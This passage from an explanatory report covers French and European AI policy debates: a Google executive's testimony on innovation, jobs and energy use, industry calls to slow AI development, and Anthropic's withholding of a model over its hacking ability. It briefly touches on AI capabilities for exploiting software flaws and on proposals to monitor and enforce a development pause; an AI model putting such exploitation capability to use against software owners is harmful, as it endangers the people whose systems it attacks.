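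Tabaka argued that AI brings useful innovations and makes an economy more competitive, which Europe needs because its growth lags behind Asia's. Google was helping the energy company Engie adjust its wind turbines to demand and weather, and the shipping company CMA CGM plan routes that burn less fuel. To spread such benefits, Tabaka argued, France needed data centres, researchers and workers who could use the tools, and companies had to adopt them urgently. Data centres were hard to build because available land and electricity were often in different places, and because unstable European rules on AI were holding back investment. Tabaka expected the legal framework to settle within months and investment to pick up after that, and didn't ask the deputies to abolish the rules.

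In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by up to sixteen months, which prolonged the uncertainty but in a direction that most companies welcomed. It is hard to tell whether the rules themselves have much reduced investment in Europe, because American companies also have more capital and a larger home market. Alombert told Télécom Paris alumni that regulation versus innovation is a false choice, because Europe may have to restrict competing systems, especially any that endanger people's minds or democracy, if it wants its own AI industry.

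Deputy Jean-Paul Lecoq told Tabaka that dockers in Le Havre feared automation and that a nearby Renault factory had replaced many workers with robots. Tabaka answered that people should think of a job as a changing series of tasks. For example, an administrative assistant would correct and improve emails drafted by software instead of writing them. That answer covers assistants who keep their jobs, but not whether employers would still need as many of them, which was the dockers' concern.

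In a more precise exchange about energy, Dominique Voynet, a Green deputy, said that an AI query used ten times as much energy as an ordinary search and that Google's carbon emissions had risen by 48% in five years. According to Assemblée nationale records, Tabaka replied that Google had quadrupled its computing power for the same amount of energy and aimed to run on carbon-free electricity around the clock by 2030. Both had a point. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, close to its earlier figure for a search, so the tenfold figure no longer holds for simple questions. But the Gemini figure leaves out training, and video or long agent tasks use far more energy. Google's data centres consumed 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, despite the efficiency gains. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data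 centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity and that their demand would more than double by 2030.

The software's users decide what it helps to optimise. Google's example was wind turbines, but Becker notes that TotalEnergies has turned to Mistral for AI to explore for oil and gas.

### When company heads asked to slow down

By September 2026, Tabaka's call for urgent adoption no longer represented the whole industry's view. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk said the race was moving too fast, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed a slowdown, as Becker reported. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's own AI laboratory, sided with the first group. Trump dismissed the talk of extinction as a hoax.

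Technocritics argue that warnings about AI are a form of advertising. The fullest version of this claim is Thibault Prévost's *Les Prophètes de l'IA* (2024), whose subtitle asks why Silicon Valley is selling the apocalypse. According to the publisher's catalogue, Lux Éditeur's *Foreign Rights*, the book presents the warnings of 2023 as a way for very rich men to keep the public in awe and hold on to their tool. There is no sign that Prévost was a guest of Saltiel's either.

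Anthropic's Mythos model is a fair test of the advertising theory. In April 2026 the company withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected corporations so that they could repair their software first. Holding back a product costs money, which counts against the theory, but the decision also drew a great deal of attention to the product. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had really jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. The warning therefore had substance but may still have been too strong. Also in June, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale with added safeguards. It also proposed a way to monitor and enforce an optional pause, which Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* compares to a committee's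 plaintive wail as the asteroid approaches.

The companies' finances are not enough to establish their motives. Altman gave safety as a reason for delaying OpenAI's stock-market listing. Anthropic listed in November, two months after Amodei's call, and raised about $81 billion, the most any company had ever raised in a listing. Alarm evidently didn't deter investors. But a profitable warning can still be correct, and whether Amodei believes it doesn't affect what the models can do.

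Amodei's detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), would require risk assessments and outside testing, let governments block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies that ask for them. Fournes wants to stop development until there are guarantees, but Amodei opposes a general pause and would let development continue after each check.
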